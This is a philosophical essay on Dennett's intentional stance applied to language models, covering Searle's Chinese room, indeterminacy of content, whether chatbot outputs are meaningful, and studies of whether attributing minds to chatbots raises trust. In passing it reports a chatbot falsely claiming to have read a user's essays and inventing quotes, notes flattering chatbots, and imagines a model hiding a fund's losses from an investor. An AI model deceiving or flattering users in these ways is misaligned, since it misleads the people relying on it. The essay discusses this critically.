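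Internal evidence would threaten interpretationism only if it left all the predictions unchanged. Blockhead is the extreme case, but a milder one could occur in practice. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models answer different questions about a patient as though a single degree of belief lay behind all their answers. Suppose researchers looked inside one of these models and found no single state that produced this consistency, only thousands of separate rules, each for its own kind of question, that happened to agree. Someone who takes a belief to be an internal state that guides behavior would conclude that the model had no belief about the patient. An interpretationist could accept the same data and make the same predictions about the model's answers, but would say that it did have a belief, because the pattern in its answers would be as real as before.

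## Can being usefully interpreted give a system real mental content?

Suppose researchers looked inside a model and found a single state behind all its answers about a patient. A realist could still ask what makes that state a belief about kidney disease. The state is a pattern of numbers, and nothing in the numbers themselves refers to kidneys. People connect it with kidneys when they read the model's answers, much as they connect the height of a column of mercury with temperature. If only readers make this connection, then however complex the model's inner workings are, it has no more beliefs about kidneys than a thermometer has about temperature.

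### Searle's room

The best-known argument of this kind is John Searle's Chinese room. In *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), Searle argues that running a computer program is never enough by itself to give something intentionality. He imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which he isn't confident he could tell from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. He then gets a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. With enough rules, he can send out replies that Chinese speakers outside the room find as good as their own. He does just what a computer running the same program would do, and he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that the program would not make a computer understand it either.

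According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's argument rests on the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax does not suffice for semantics, meaning that rules about the shapes of symbols do not determine what the symbols are about. Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, and he thought that anything with the same causal powers could think too. But he held that no program could supply those powers.

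Many people answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant. A defender of the room can reply that the man's head would then contain a second mind that does understand Chinese. That sounds far-fetched, but the story doesn't rule it out, because the man can only report what he himself doesn't understand.

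The rulebook in Searle's Chinese room can contain any program, including the exact arithmetic of a language model that represents the positions of pieces on an Othello board. If Searle is right, someone could work through that arithmetic by hand without learning that it had anything to do with Othello. So discoveries about a model's inner workings do not answer his argument.

His explanation depends on a distinction between two kinds of intentionality. The word "Berdychiv" on a map has derived intentionality, because it is about a town only through the way people use it. A person's thought about the town has original intentionality, because it is about Berdychiv without anyone assigning it that meaning. Searle thinks computers are like maps, and that people are speaking metaphorically when they say a computer "knows" something.

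### A vending machine in Panama

Defenders of thinking machines usually reply that a computer's intentionality isn't derived. As Nanay (2006) points out, Dennett (1988) takes a rather surprising approach instead, arguing in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* that human intentionality is derived as well.

Dennett starts with an American soft-drink machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. If a worthless slug produces the same state, we call that a mistake, but only because people built the machine to detect quarters. Suppose someone then ships it to Panama, whose quarter-balboa coins from 1966 to 1984 are indistinguishable from quarters to a standard vending machine. If the local drinks company chose it to detect those coins, the same state now means "quarter-balboa" and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

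Searle would accept all this, because a vending machine is only an artifact, so Dennett describes a far more sophisticated one. A man who wants to see the 25th century has himself frozen inside a robot that must protect him until 2401. He can't give it orders while frozen, so he designs it to find energy, avoid danger, learn from its errors and make alliances with other robots. It may even adopt projects that harm him. Dennett says that if the robot's intentionality is merely derived because someone built it for a purpose, ours must be too. He adopts Richard Dawkins's view that living things are "survival machines" for their genes, which makes us to our genes roughly what the robot is to the frozen man.

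This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a machine can't have real mental content just because someone made it. It is less effective against Searle, who can say that evolution built brains with the right causal powers, just as it built stomachs that really digest food.

The word "derived" is also a problem. A word on a map gets its meaning from people who already have thoughts about the town it names, but genes have no thoughts. Dennett sees the difficulty and asks how the literal could depend on the metaphorical. He answers that natural selection can favor a design for one reason rather than another without representing the reason. For example, it favored hearts because they pump blood, not because of their rhythm. This may explain how we came to have thoughts, but it doesn't show that their meaning is merely derived. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*,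 note that most philosophers who explain content by evolution, such as Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, are realists about it for that reason. If selection gives a heart a real function, it could give a belief real content.

Dretske allowed that an artifact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have any when it was first made. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end point after which a creature's states have a fixed meaning and can be wrong. Language models do have something like that end point, because developers normally stop adjusting a model's weights before they release it. But it is hard to say what training gave the model's states the function of representing. A state that helps predict the next word in detective stories might represent alibis, or only the way people write about them.

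### Who interprets the interpreter?

To follow Dennett's recipe, someone must decide to treat a thing as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe. Both are mental acts. Suppose Ann has beliefs because Ben interprets her as having them. Ben can do that only if he has beliefs about Ann. If he has those because Carol interprets him, Carol needs beliefs too. The chain might go on forever, or it might lead back to Ann, who would then have beliefs only because she has beliefs. Otherwise it ends with someone whose beliefs don't consist in being interpreted, and that person has original intentionality.

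Fodor and Lepore find a similar difficulty in Dennett's use of evolution. He sometimes says that when we ask what natural selection designed our minds for, we take the intentional stance towards "Mother Nature". But taking that stance requires the minds he wants to explain. Fodor and Lepore leave open whether this is circular.

They also object to the idea, close to Stich's, that we attribute to others the beliefs we would express ourselves in their place. A three-year-old who hears his father discussing an obscure distinction in philosophy might conclude that his father has beliefs about it that he, the child, could not express. The child is surely right, but on this view his thought contradicts itself, because he can't attribute a belief that he can't express.

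The best answer to all three objections is that a system only has to be interpretable to have beliefs, and nobody has to actually interpret it, just as sugar in a sealed jar is soluble even if it never touches water. Dennett's test for a real pattern already works this way, since a shorter description of the dots can exist without anyone having thought of it. Ann's beliefs then depend on her behavior and on what would predict it, so the chain from Ben to Carol never starts. The three-year-old's father has beliefs that a better interpreter could state. If a chatbot agent working unwatched overnight has beliefs, it has them while it works, not only once someone reads its output in the morning.

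This answer stops the regress, but it still explains belief by what an imaginary believer would conclude, so someone who lacked the idea of belief couldn't learn it this way. An interpretationist might accept that, or might replace the imaginary interpreter with a program that predicts Ann's behavior without having a mind. Such a program could use a state labelled B17 to predict that she will hurry to the shop. But for B17 to count as the belief that the shop closes at six, something has to match the label with that content, and more than one match might work.

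### When two interpretations fit

Dennett discusses a frog that snaps at a lead pellet. We could say that its eye signalled "fly" and was wrong, or that the eye correctly signalled "small dark moving thing" and a later stage of processing made the mistake. Both accounts predict the same snap, but they give the signal different contents.

A result from logic, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous, seems to make the problem much worse. Let *I* be the ordinary interpretation of a chatbot's words. It pairs each name *a* with a thing, *I*(*a*), and each predicate *F* with the set of things it applies to, *I*(*F*). Let π be a rule that swaps Paris with Berdychiv and leaves everything else alone. We can then define a crooked interpretation *J*:

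*J*(*a*) = π(*I*(*a*)) and *J*(*F*) = {π(*x*) : *x* ∈ *I*(*F*)}.

Since π never maps two things to the same thing, *J*(*a*) is in *J*(*F*) exactly when *I*(*a*) is in *I*(*F*). On the crooked interpretation, "Berdychiv" refers to Paris, and "is in Ukraine" applies to Paris and to everything in Ukraine except Berdychiv. "Berdychiv is in Ukraine" is therefore true on both interpretations. Every other sentence of this kind is also true on one interpretation exactly when it is true on the other. We therefore couldn't work out which interpretation is correct from any list of the chatbot's true and false statements.

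An interpretationist can rightly reply that the crooked interpretation is just the ordinary one plus a pointless swap. It takes longer to state and predicts nothing extra, so Dennett's preference for shorter descriptions rules it out.

An interpretation's usefulness doesn't rule out similar rivals. Suppose a chatbot says that Balzac married in Berdychiv. We could interpret it as believing this, or as believing that reliable books say so. The second interpretation is hardly more complicated, and both predict nearly all the same replies. Because chatbots can describe a story as a popular myth, we could sometimes distinguish the belief that Balzac married there from the belief that most books say he did. It is much harder to distinguish the first belief from the belief that *reliable* books say he did.

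Dennett accepts the consequence, as he did for the rival interpretations of Ella. He imagines that someone takes Jones to another planet, where he sees a schmorse, an animal that only trained biologists can distinguish from a horse. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about whether Jones is mistakenly thinking "horse", correctly thinking "schmorse", or thinking neither. His opponents think there must be one, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett adds that we have no special authority over what our own innermost thoughts mean.

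Dennett counted W. V. Quine among his predecessors. Quine argued that rival translations of a language could fit all its speakers' behavior equally well. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* objects that this thesis has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests, and that Dennett makes unnecessary opponents by taking on everyone who disagrees with Quine.

We can accept some indeterminacy in the frog's case and say only that it detected something to eat. Indeterminacy is harder to accept in our own thoughts. A woman planning a trip to Berdychiv seems to know that she is thinking about the town and not about books that mention it, and her behavior supports her, since she will buy a ticket to the town. A chatbot that only answers questions gives us less to go on, but an agent that booked the train, noticed that the line was closed and found a bus would be hard to interpret as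 concerned only with books. For an interpretationist, then, the more kinds of things a system does, the more definite its beliefs can be. A realist will say that the wider range of behavior only makes the beliefs easier for us to discover.

### Can a stance create a fact?

Fodor and Lepore think interpretivism, their name for the family of views that includes Dennett's, has a more basic problem. They find it mysterious "how you could make facts out of stances". Their example is a forest that stops topsoil from washing away. Either ecology justifies saying that this is what the trees are for, or it doesn't. We could tell children that Father Erosion wants the soil and the Tree Fairy is protecting it, but the story wouldn't give the trees a function they lacked. Similarly, they think, we can't give beliefs content by taking a stance towards evolution.

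A mild realist can agree, because on that view the stance lets people see a pattern that was already there. The criticism is more damaging to other things Dennett wrote. Fodor and Lepore quote his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although we can't do without talking about them. If there are no beliefs, it is hard to see how evolution could have selected creatures for having true ones.

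Fodor and Lepore also reject Dennett's argument that we can't predict an agent's behavior without assuming that it is rational. Dennett had accepted that we can predict some mistakes without this assumption, but they think we can predict sensible behavior without it too. We can expect a newspaper boy to deliver tomorrow's paper because he intends to and people usually do what they intend, without asking what he gains by it. We can likewise expect a flattering chatbot to praise a bad poem without asking whether praising it is rational. Fodor and Lepore think we need only reliable laws that connect mental states with each other and with behavior.

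If beliefs and desires are real states that obey psychological laws, a realist can explain successful predictions at least as well as an interpretationist can, by saying that the predictions work because the states exist and obey those laws. Fodor and Lepore claim only that Dennett hasn't ruled out such laws, so his success at predicting people gives us no special reason to think that interpretation is part of what belief is.

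### Bats and boots

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye apply the worry about content to chatbots. They argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that language models cannot plausibly have them.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita mistakes a baseball bat caught in a window for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false, although the sentence would be true on the interpretation her listeners find more natural. They conclude that her intention determines what "bat" means. Similarly, "There is something in the boot" may be about footwear or the back of a car, depending on whether the speaker is using Canadian or British English.

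They then generalize from such cases. A community could have attached any meaning to a sound or mark, so a speaker has to latch on to one set of conventions. She doesn't have to think about conventions to do this. It is enough that she has a concept of the animal and that a thought containing it leads her to speak.

They support the second premise by describing how models work. Before a model processes a text, software divides the text into frequent strings of characters, which often don't match units of meaning. The string "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it means the animal or the club. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and the input doesn't indicate which sort of data it is, so they doubt that the network could intend to refer to anything.

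An interpretationist can accept the first premise and deny the second, because on the interpretationist view a system has an intention if attributing it best explains what the system does. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which mammals can fly, and it answers, "Bats." If we attribute to it an intention to talk about the animal, we can predict that when the user asks what they eat, it will mention insects or fruit, not the sport of cricket.

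Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that there is any fact about what "bat" means in such an answer. They say that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, as someone might with an ant's trail in the sand that happened to look like an English sentence. Unlike the ant, though, a chatbot can go on to give a sensible reply to the next question. Interpretationists rely on this consistency, and the reader's pretence does not explain it.

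Their claim about vectors is true only of the model's first step. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain how later steps separate the senses of a word. During training, a model improves its predictions by giving "racket" one set of numbers when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and another when words like "din" and "awful" are. Stone and Stojnić cite strong evidence that models generally encode such differences.

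Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue, more broadly, that any set of vectors allows infinitely many interpretations. That is correct, but someone could reinterpret Sita's concepts by the same method that swapped Paris with Berdychiv. If the possibility of other interpretations deprives a model's states of content, it casts doubt on the content of her concepts too. To attribute content to her concepts but not to the model's states, a realist has to explain what connects her concept to bats and show that nothing similar connects the model's states to them.

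### What the sentence means and what the speaker means

Stone and Stojnić start from three conflicting claims: chatbots produce meaningful language, meaningful language requires an intention to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye resolve the conflict by denying that chatbots produce meaningful language. An interpretationist credits chatbots with intentions, as Cappelen and Dever do for other reasons. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires intentions, even when people are speaking.

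They imagine a doctor who points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He doesn't know that two patients have swapped rooms or that his watch has stopped. The nurse gives the medicine to the wrong woman at the wrong time, and can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. In another case, a speaker who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae says "rats" by mistake. Her sentence is false and would be marked wrong in a quiz, although she didn't mean to talk about rats. In both cases, what the speaker meant differs from what the words meant.

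Stone and Stojnić hold that someone produces an English word when a process in her mind selects it from her stored vocabulary, and when that entry goes back through other speakers to the word's origin. Waves that happen to carve "Spain" in the sand meet neither condition. They argue that language models meet both, because the models learn words from how people use them and then select among those words. On this view, a model's words have their usual meanings, just as a chess computer makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

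Pronouns seem to pose a special problem, since "she" can refer to anyone female. Stone and Stojnić argue that linguistic rules, not intentions, determine what a pronoun refers to. People who read "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan. If they were looking for what the writer probably intended, they would choose Thatcher, because that reading makes sense.

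The example of Sita's bat is compatible with both papers. Stone and Stojnić can also say that her sentence was false, because her mind selected the word for the animal. The slip about rats is a better test, and it favors them, since the thought behind the sentence was about cats. A defender of intentions could answer that a slip has meaning only because people who do have intentions keep the language going. That is probably true, but chatbots also use a language that people keep going.

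Their view also makes it easy to say that a chatbot is wrong. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was actually reading her essays. It replied that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. If its words meant nothing, the reply would be neither true nor false, and we could say only that it would have been false if a person had written it.

Stone and Stojnić's account gives much less support to the claim that chatbots have beliefs than to the claim that their sentences are meaningful. They set aside whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain when it produces that sentence. They imagine a bot that finds relevant passages in a collection of texts and combines them using simple rules for paraphrasing. Everyone would agree that this bot had no mind, but on their account its sentences would be as meaningful as a person's.

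Some of what makes chatbots useful can be explained without mental states. The columnist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days when the usual camps were closed. It listed almost a dozen, and he enrolled his children in one. The list helped him because the names referred to real camps and the information was right, which could also be true of a printed directory.

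## Does the intentional stance encourage trust that language models have not earned?

Critics of the intentional stance worry that people will move from usefully describing a language model as knowing things to trusting it. A parent who finds a holiday camp in a printed directory will probably phone to check that it is still running, but may not bother if a chatbot suggests the camp and the parent thinks it *knows* which camps are open, because people who know such things usually mention it if their information is old.

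When we say that a person knows something, we expect them not only to give right answers but also to say when they are unsure, stand by what they told us, and take responsibility if they were wrong. According to the critics, people expect the same of a chatbot when they say that it "knows" or "understands". People who take the intentional stance may then predict most of the chatbot's replies correctly and still be wrong to expect these other things of it.

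Suppose a pharmacist and a chatbot each answer 100 questions about whether it is safe to combine two medicines, with these invented results:

| | Right | Wrong, with a warning | Wrong, without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 95 | 4 | 1 |
| Chatbot | 95 | 0 | 5 |

We can predict the pharmacist's answers from "she knows about medicines" as well as we can predict the chatbot's from "it knows about medicines". But the pharmacist hesitated over four of her five mistakes and sent the customer to a doctor, while the chatbot gave every answer with the same confidence. A customer who treats the two alike is five times as likely to act on a mistake when he asks the chatbot.

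Real chatbots often express doubt, and Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models act in line with the probabilities they state. This makes them consistent but not necessarily right. A model that is always 90% sure of the same falsehood is easy to predict, but it would be dangerous to rely on. The same is true of people. The intentional stance works as well on a man who believes that the earth is flat as on an astronomer, but only the astronomer is a good source on eclipses. Since being able to predict a model is not by itself a reason to trust what it says, the critics have to explain why successful prediction would lead people to trust it.

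### Counterfeit people

In *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, Dennett warned about machines that pass for people in conversation, comparing them to counterfeit money. He argued that we can hardly avoid taking the intentional stance towards something that talks sensibly to us, so anyone who controls such machines can exploit the habit.

Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reports that he called for "horrific penalties" for people who disable the watermarks that would identify AI systems, or who pass on technology without them. He also wanted the makers to be liable for any misuse of their products or of what those products produce.

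A reader of the philosophy site Daily Nous thought Dennett would have little to say to someone who had read his theory and replied that it is *useful* to treat counterfeit people as if they were real.

Dennett could say that his theory concerns one kind of usefulness, prediction. A lonely man may find it comforting to treat a chatbot as a friend, but doing so also means predicting that it will wonder where he is if he stops writing. That prediction is wrong if the chatbot runs only when someone sends it a message.

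The charge that Dennett's warning about counterfeit people contradicts his theory is stronger for a perfect counterfeit, one that kept its promises, remembered its friends and passed every other test that people pass. Dennett could not object that it lacked some inner ingredient, because he denied that comprehension is anything more than competence. He could still object that it misled people about what it was. A chatbot may believe, in Dennett's sense, that Balzac married in Berdychiv and still deceive its readers by signing its letters as a retired schoolteacher from Leeds. His warning is therefore compatible with his theory, which counted even thermostats as believers and did not make every believer a person.

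In his essay, Dennett argues that there is a danger, but he does not measure how often people trust a chatbot because it is fluent, or whether people who know they are talking to a machine are any safer.

### An instinct that misleads

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, makes the stronger charge that the stance gives users a false belief. He treats it as an instinct, probably evolved with language, that makes us attribute thoughts and feelings to anything that can hold even a partly sensible conversation. Chatbots strengthen this assumption by writing "I believe" or "I understand", phrases that are common in their training data. Worden considers these statements false because nothing happens inside the computer except digital electronics. But this description, like the fact that models multiply matrices, is too general to rule out beliefs.

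Worden's more specific argument concerns the "common ground", the facts that two speakers share and know they share. When Ann tells Ben "He will come", Ben knows that "he" is Fred because Fred is the only man they can both see. The common ground also includes an understanding of what the conversation is for. Speakers expect each other to stick to the truth in a factual discussion, but not in a fairy tale. Worden thinks that language models only imitate conversations between people who had a common ground, and can shift from one common ground to another in the middle of a reply. He thinks they invent facts because they have no settled understanding that the present discussion is factual.

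Worden offers this as an argument, without experiments on how well models keep track of a conversation. It is too strong to say that models have no common ground with their users, because a chatbot that remembers a nut allergy ten messages later is tracking something its user also knows. But Worden is right to worry that users assume a chatbot shares their understanding that a question is serious and only true answers will do. That assumption failed with the invented book attributed to a real publisher, and nothing in the wording showed it.

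Worden also argues that a good record may not justify trust. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up its answers in an enormous table whose origin nobody knows. Even if it gets 120 test problems right, we have no reason to trust it with the next one, because our only theory of the program is the table itself. We trust a pocket calculator because engineers have a short theory of how it works, from which they can prove that it will multiply any two numbers. Worden says that no such theory of a large neural network is possible, so its passing one test is no evidence that it will pass the next.

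Worden's view overlooks the possibility that an intentional description is a short theory of the model. Smolin and Wilder's account of belief predicted the strongest models' decisions in a domain it had not been fitted to, which Worden gives us no reason to expect. Such a theory is still much weaker than the calculator's proof. It predicts what a model will usually do, but a hospital also needs to know about the rare occasions when the model does something else. By Worden's standard we couldn't trust doctors either, since nobody has a short theory of a brain. But we have long experience of how tired or confused doctors behave, and far less of how models go wrong.

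### Knowing better

Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, proposes that telling people chatbots have no minds won't solve the problem. Throughout human evolution, anything that could keep up a fluent conversation was a living body that could go hungry, get hurt or die. Macrine argues that our brains came to treat fluent conversation as almost certain evidence of such a being, and that a fact learned later doesn't reach the part of the mind that draws this inference. Similarly, two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal.

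Macrine describes an experiment that could refute this hypothesis. Participants would use two systems built on the same model, one that only writes and another that also has a voice and calls itself "I". The experimenters would tell participants that both are language models without any inner life, and ask them to confirm that they understood. They would then ask whether each system has a mind, and separately measure how quickly participants correct each system's errors, how much they confide in it, and whether they follow its advice. If Macrine is right, participants will describe the two systems identically but treat the one with a voice more like a person. The hypothesis fails if their behavior matches their stated beliefs, or if they treat both systems the same way.

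Macrine concludes that designers should change the signals rather than add disclaimers. A chatbot might write "The pattern matches" instead of "I understand", or show an error message instead of an apology. But these replacements are often less informative. If a chatbot writes "I understand that you need the Linux version", a programmer can see how it has interpreted his request and correct any mistake.

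People who treat a machine as if it had a mind are also not always confused. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, argue that Dennett's distinction between the design stance and the intentional stance helps explain why people regard robots as designed objects and yet interact with them as if they were real agents. The same person can use the design stance to say what a robot is and the intentional stance to deal with it, as Dennett's chess player did with the computer. On this reading, someone who thanks a chatbot hasn't been hijacked unless she also follows advice that she would have checked if it had come in a plainer form, and experimenters can test for that.

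### Do people rely more on a chatbot that seems to have a mind?

Researchers have tested whether attributing mental states to chatbots increases trust in them in two ways, by asking people what they think of a chatbot and by changing how the chatbot behaves. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, took the first approach with 410 American adults in the summer of 2024. In each of forty trials, participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer supposedly from ChatGPT, and could then change their own answer. They also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 for consciousness and for twenty other mental states.

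The advice really came from earlier participants, which let the experimenters control it, and it was right only 62% of the time. Participants were about as accurate on their own. When the advice contradicted them, which happened in 39% of cases, they switched 58% of the time. They changed about nine answers out of forty, and their accuracy stayed at 63%.

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious did not take more of its advice. The correlation was slightly negative (*r* = −0.10), and the statistical evidence against a positive one was roughly 50 to 1. People who credited it with feelings such as happiness or hope also took slightly less of its advice. But those who credited it with "intelligence", a group of ratings including reasoning, memory and knowing, took its advice much more often.

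Critics tend to treat believing that a chatbot has an inner life and believing that it knows things as one belief, but the result separates them. The first seems to do little to make people defer to the chatbot, whereas the second goes with deference, as the trust objection to the word "knows" claims. This is still a correlation. Someone whom ChatGPT had often helped might reasonably both rate it as intelligent and take its advice.

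The study also bears on Macrine's hypothesis that people who deny that a machine has a mind will still rely on it as if it had one. Macrine counts the study as direct evidence of a gap between what people say about a system and how they treat it. Colombatto and colleagues did find a gap, but in the opposite direction. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said that they trusted it more in general (*r* = 0.25), but they didn't follow its advice more.

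Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States talk to different versions of GPT-4o, after telling them it was an AI. Some versions had a name such as Alex, used emojis and varied their speed as a person does. Others were warm and asked friendly questions. The rest had both sets of features or neither.

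The version with both seemed more human than the version with neither, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52), but not significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire and with a game in which participants staked real money on the chatbot's good behavior. They found no general increase in trust, but the same features raised it in some groups and lowered it in others.

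This comes fairly close to the experiment Macrine proposed, since everyone knew they were talking to a chatbot and only the signals differed. A broad rise in trust would have supported the hypothesis, but none appeared. But the conversations were about harmless subjects, and trusting a partner with money is different from believing what it says about medicines. The chatbot may also have had little room to seem more intelligent, since the same team had found in an earlier study of 1,100 people in ten countries that 90% already rated it as at least somewhat intelligent.

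That earlier study also gives a reason to be careful with ratings. When the researchers offered "conscious" as an option on a scale, 75% of people chose it. When they asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed and fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness.

In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people used a chatbot to look up answers and had tools to check them. When the chatbot was wrong, they did agree more often with a warm version than with a neutral one. Some participants trusted it too little and checked everything, while others never checked at all. People who understood more about chatbots got more answers right when the chatbot was wrong, which is some evidence against Macrine's claim that education will have only limited effects.

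Other evidence fits the hypothesis better. Macrine reports a 2024 experiment with 2,165 participants, in which adding a synthetic voice made a language model seem both more human and more accurate. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) cites work by Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more inclined to flatter. If both results hold up, friendly chatbots will make more errors, and people will be more likely to believe those errors.

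People may trust a chatbot too much even if it shows no sign of a mind, just as drivers follow satellite navigation down closed roads without thinking it has beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant while answering questions with a tempting wrong answer. Good advice improved their scores, and faulty advice pushed them below those of people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant made people more confident even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave did not vary how human the assistant seemed, so the results may have had nothing to do with the intentional stance.

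Together, the experiments support a narrower objection than the one Dennett, Worden and Macrine make. How human a chatbot seems has an uneven effect on trust, and how conscious it seems has almost none. How knowledgeable it seems matters more, and a warm manner can make a wrong answer more persuasive. None of the studies tested whether describing a chatbot as having beliefs, as a philosopher or journalist might, changes how much people rely on it.

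### Research and blame

Misplaced trust is not the only harm that critics attribute to the stance. Ibrahim and Cheng think that it narrows research, because scientists who picture a model as a kind of person look for human solutions to its problems. They begin by measuring how common this way of writing is. For each sentence about a system, they hide the system's name and ask another language model how likely various pronouns would be in its place. The score is

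*A* = log(*P*(he or she) / *P*(it)).

If "he" and "she" together have a probability of 6% and "it" has 3%, then *A* is log 2, which is above zero, so the sentence counts as anthropomorphic. An abstract counts as anthropomorphic if it contains at least one such sentence. The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024 among those about language models, and from 34% to 40% in computer science as a whole.

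These figures measure wording. Ibrahim and Cheng rely on examples to argue that the wording reflects assumptions and that those assumptions hold research back. In one example, developers have models reason in written steps, as people do when thinking aloud, although other researchers have had some success with models that pass their internal state to the next step without turning it into words. Ibrahim and Cheng allow that the human comparison has been productive, and recommend using both approaches. Written reasoning can also help people investigate what models have done. The investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face learned a good deal from what the agents had written, and would have had much less to read if the agents had reasoned without words.

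Salvaggio's objection is political. He objects to what he calls the radical intentionalist stance, which treats a model's intentions as the only explanation worth having and ignores the decisions of the people who built it. He doesn't condemn the intentional stance itself, and admits that he often asks what a model is trying to do. He thinks the radical version suits the industry because it shifts responsibility from the company that designed the machine to the machine itself, and encourages governments to regulate the product rather than the company. Designers don't choose every output, he says, but they set the range of possible outputs and decide what the system is allowed to do.

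His article is an opinion piece, but some evidence supports part of the mechanism. According to Freire and colleagues, Petersen and Almor found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affects how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. A company that says "the model decided to" may therefore benefit from describing the model as an agent.

The intentional stance does not require people to divide the blame in this way. When a dog bites a postman, people explain the bite by what the dog wanted or feared, and the owner still pays. Dennett recommended the intentional stance for chess computers and also strict liability for the makers of counterfeit people. It would be a mistake to excuse a company because its model had a motive, or to deny the motive just to make sure the company pays.

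### Attributing a mind in order to distrust it

People also take the intentional stance towards those they don't trust. A customer's belief that a car dealer wants to get rid of a particular car will lead him to look under the bonnet. Similarly, someone who thinks a chatbot wants to please her can predict that it will praise her business plan if she sounds proud of it, so she can tell it that a rival wrote the plan and ask what is wrong with the plan.

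A critic can answer that the word "wants" may suggest the wrong remedy. Ibrahim and Cheng point out that if we think of flattery as a character flaw, we may try to fix it by telling the model to be more independent, as we might tell a timid colleague. Engineers therefore need the design stance as well. But a user can't retrain the model, so attributing a wish to it gives her a more practical warning.

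Refusing to use mental terms has its own dangers. Freire and colleagues report that Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2022 survey of the debate, proposes saying that a system's output contains an answer instead of saying that the system knows it. This wording is safer, but it applies equally to a chatbot that will repeat the answer tomorrow and to one that will contradict it in the next line. It therefore leaves out what a user most needs to find out, whereas saying that the system knows the answer makes a claim that tests can refute.

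Avoiding intentional language is a more serious problem when a system does harm. Suppose a chatbot writes in its hidden reasoning that a fund is about to fail and that the investor must not find out, then tells him that his money is safe. "The model produced inconsistent outputs" is an accurate report, but a supervisor who read it would probably treat the problem as a minor error. "It is hiding the losses from him" would make her ask whether it was hiding anything else, from him or from other people.

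Ibrahim and Cheng prefer to describe such behavior as role play, partly because researchers tend to treat one deceptive conversation as evidence that the whole model is deceitful. They are right to object to that inference. But a chatbot playing a swindler may still carry out the fraud, and the investor will then lose his money whether or not the model is deceitful. Salvaggio makes a similar concession from the other side. He criticizes people who hold so strictly to the design stance that they call a model's text meaningless, because text that runs a program affects the world whatever produced it.

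### Does the objection reach the theory?

Whether the objection counts against the intentional stance itself depends on what the stance is supposed to establish. For an interpretationist, the bad consequences of attributing a belief don't affect whether the attribution is correct. If telling children that a dog is friendly leads them to pull its tail, that is a reason to choose our words more carefully around children, not evidence that the dog is unfriendly.

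Van Dijk and colleagues justify attributing mental states to a model by the good it does, so as pragmatists they must also count the harm. Shanahan similarly judges the stance by its effects, considering it harmless shorthand until people take it literally. A pragmatist might then let engineers say that a chatbot understands medicines but advise a hospital against saying so on its website, though the chatbot is the same in both cases. That is sensible advice about wording, but a rather odd account of whether the chatbot understands medicines, because the answer would become yes if the public were better informed.

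The objection exposes a weakness in Dennett's method. The predictor starts from what a thing ought to know, given its experience, and revises downward. For a person this is a modest starting point, since nobody has read very much. But a language model has processed more text about medicine than any doctor could read in a lifetime, so a user who follows the method begins by expecting an expert. He can revise that estimate only by noticing the chatbot's mistakes, which is hard when he is asking about medicines because he doesn't know the answers. Users can correct their expectations quickly in chess, where a bad move soon becomes obvious, but only slowly, if at all, on the subjects where they most need help.

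Even so, the problem comes from following the recipe on too little evidence. The customer who relied on the chatbot because "it knows about medicines" predicted that it would warn him when it was unsure. That prediction was false, so his interpretation fails Dennett's own test. On the best interpretation in the table, the chatbot has mostly true beliefs about medicines and gives no sign of which ones are false. That interpretation also takes the intentional stance, and nobody who accepted it would take the pills without checking.

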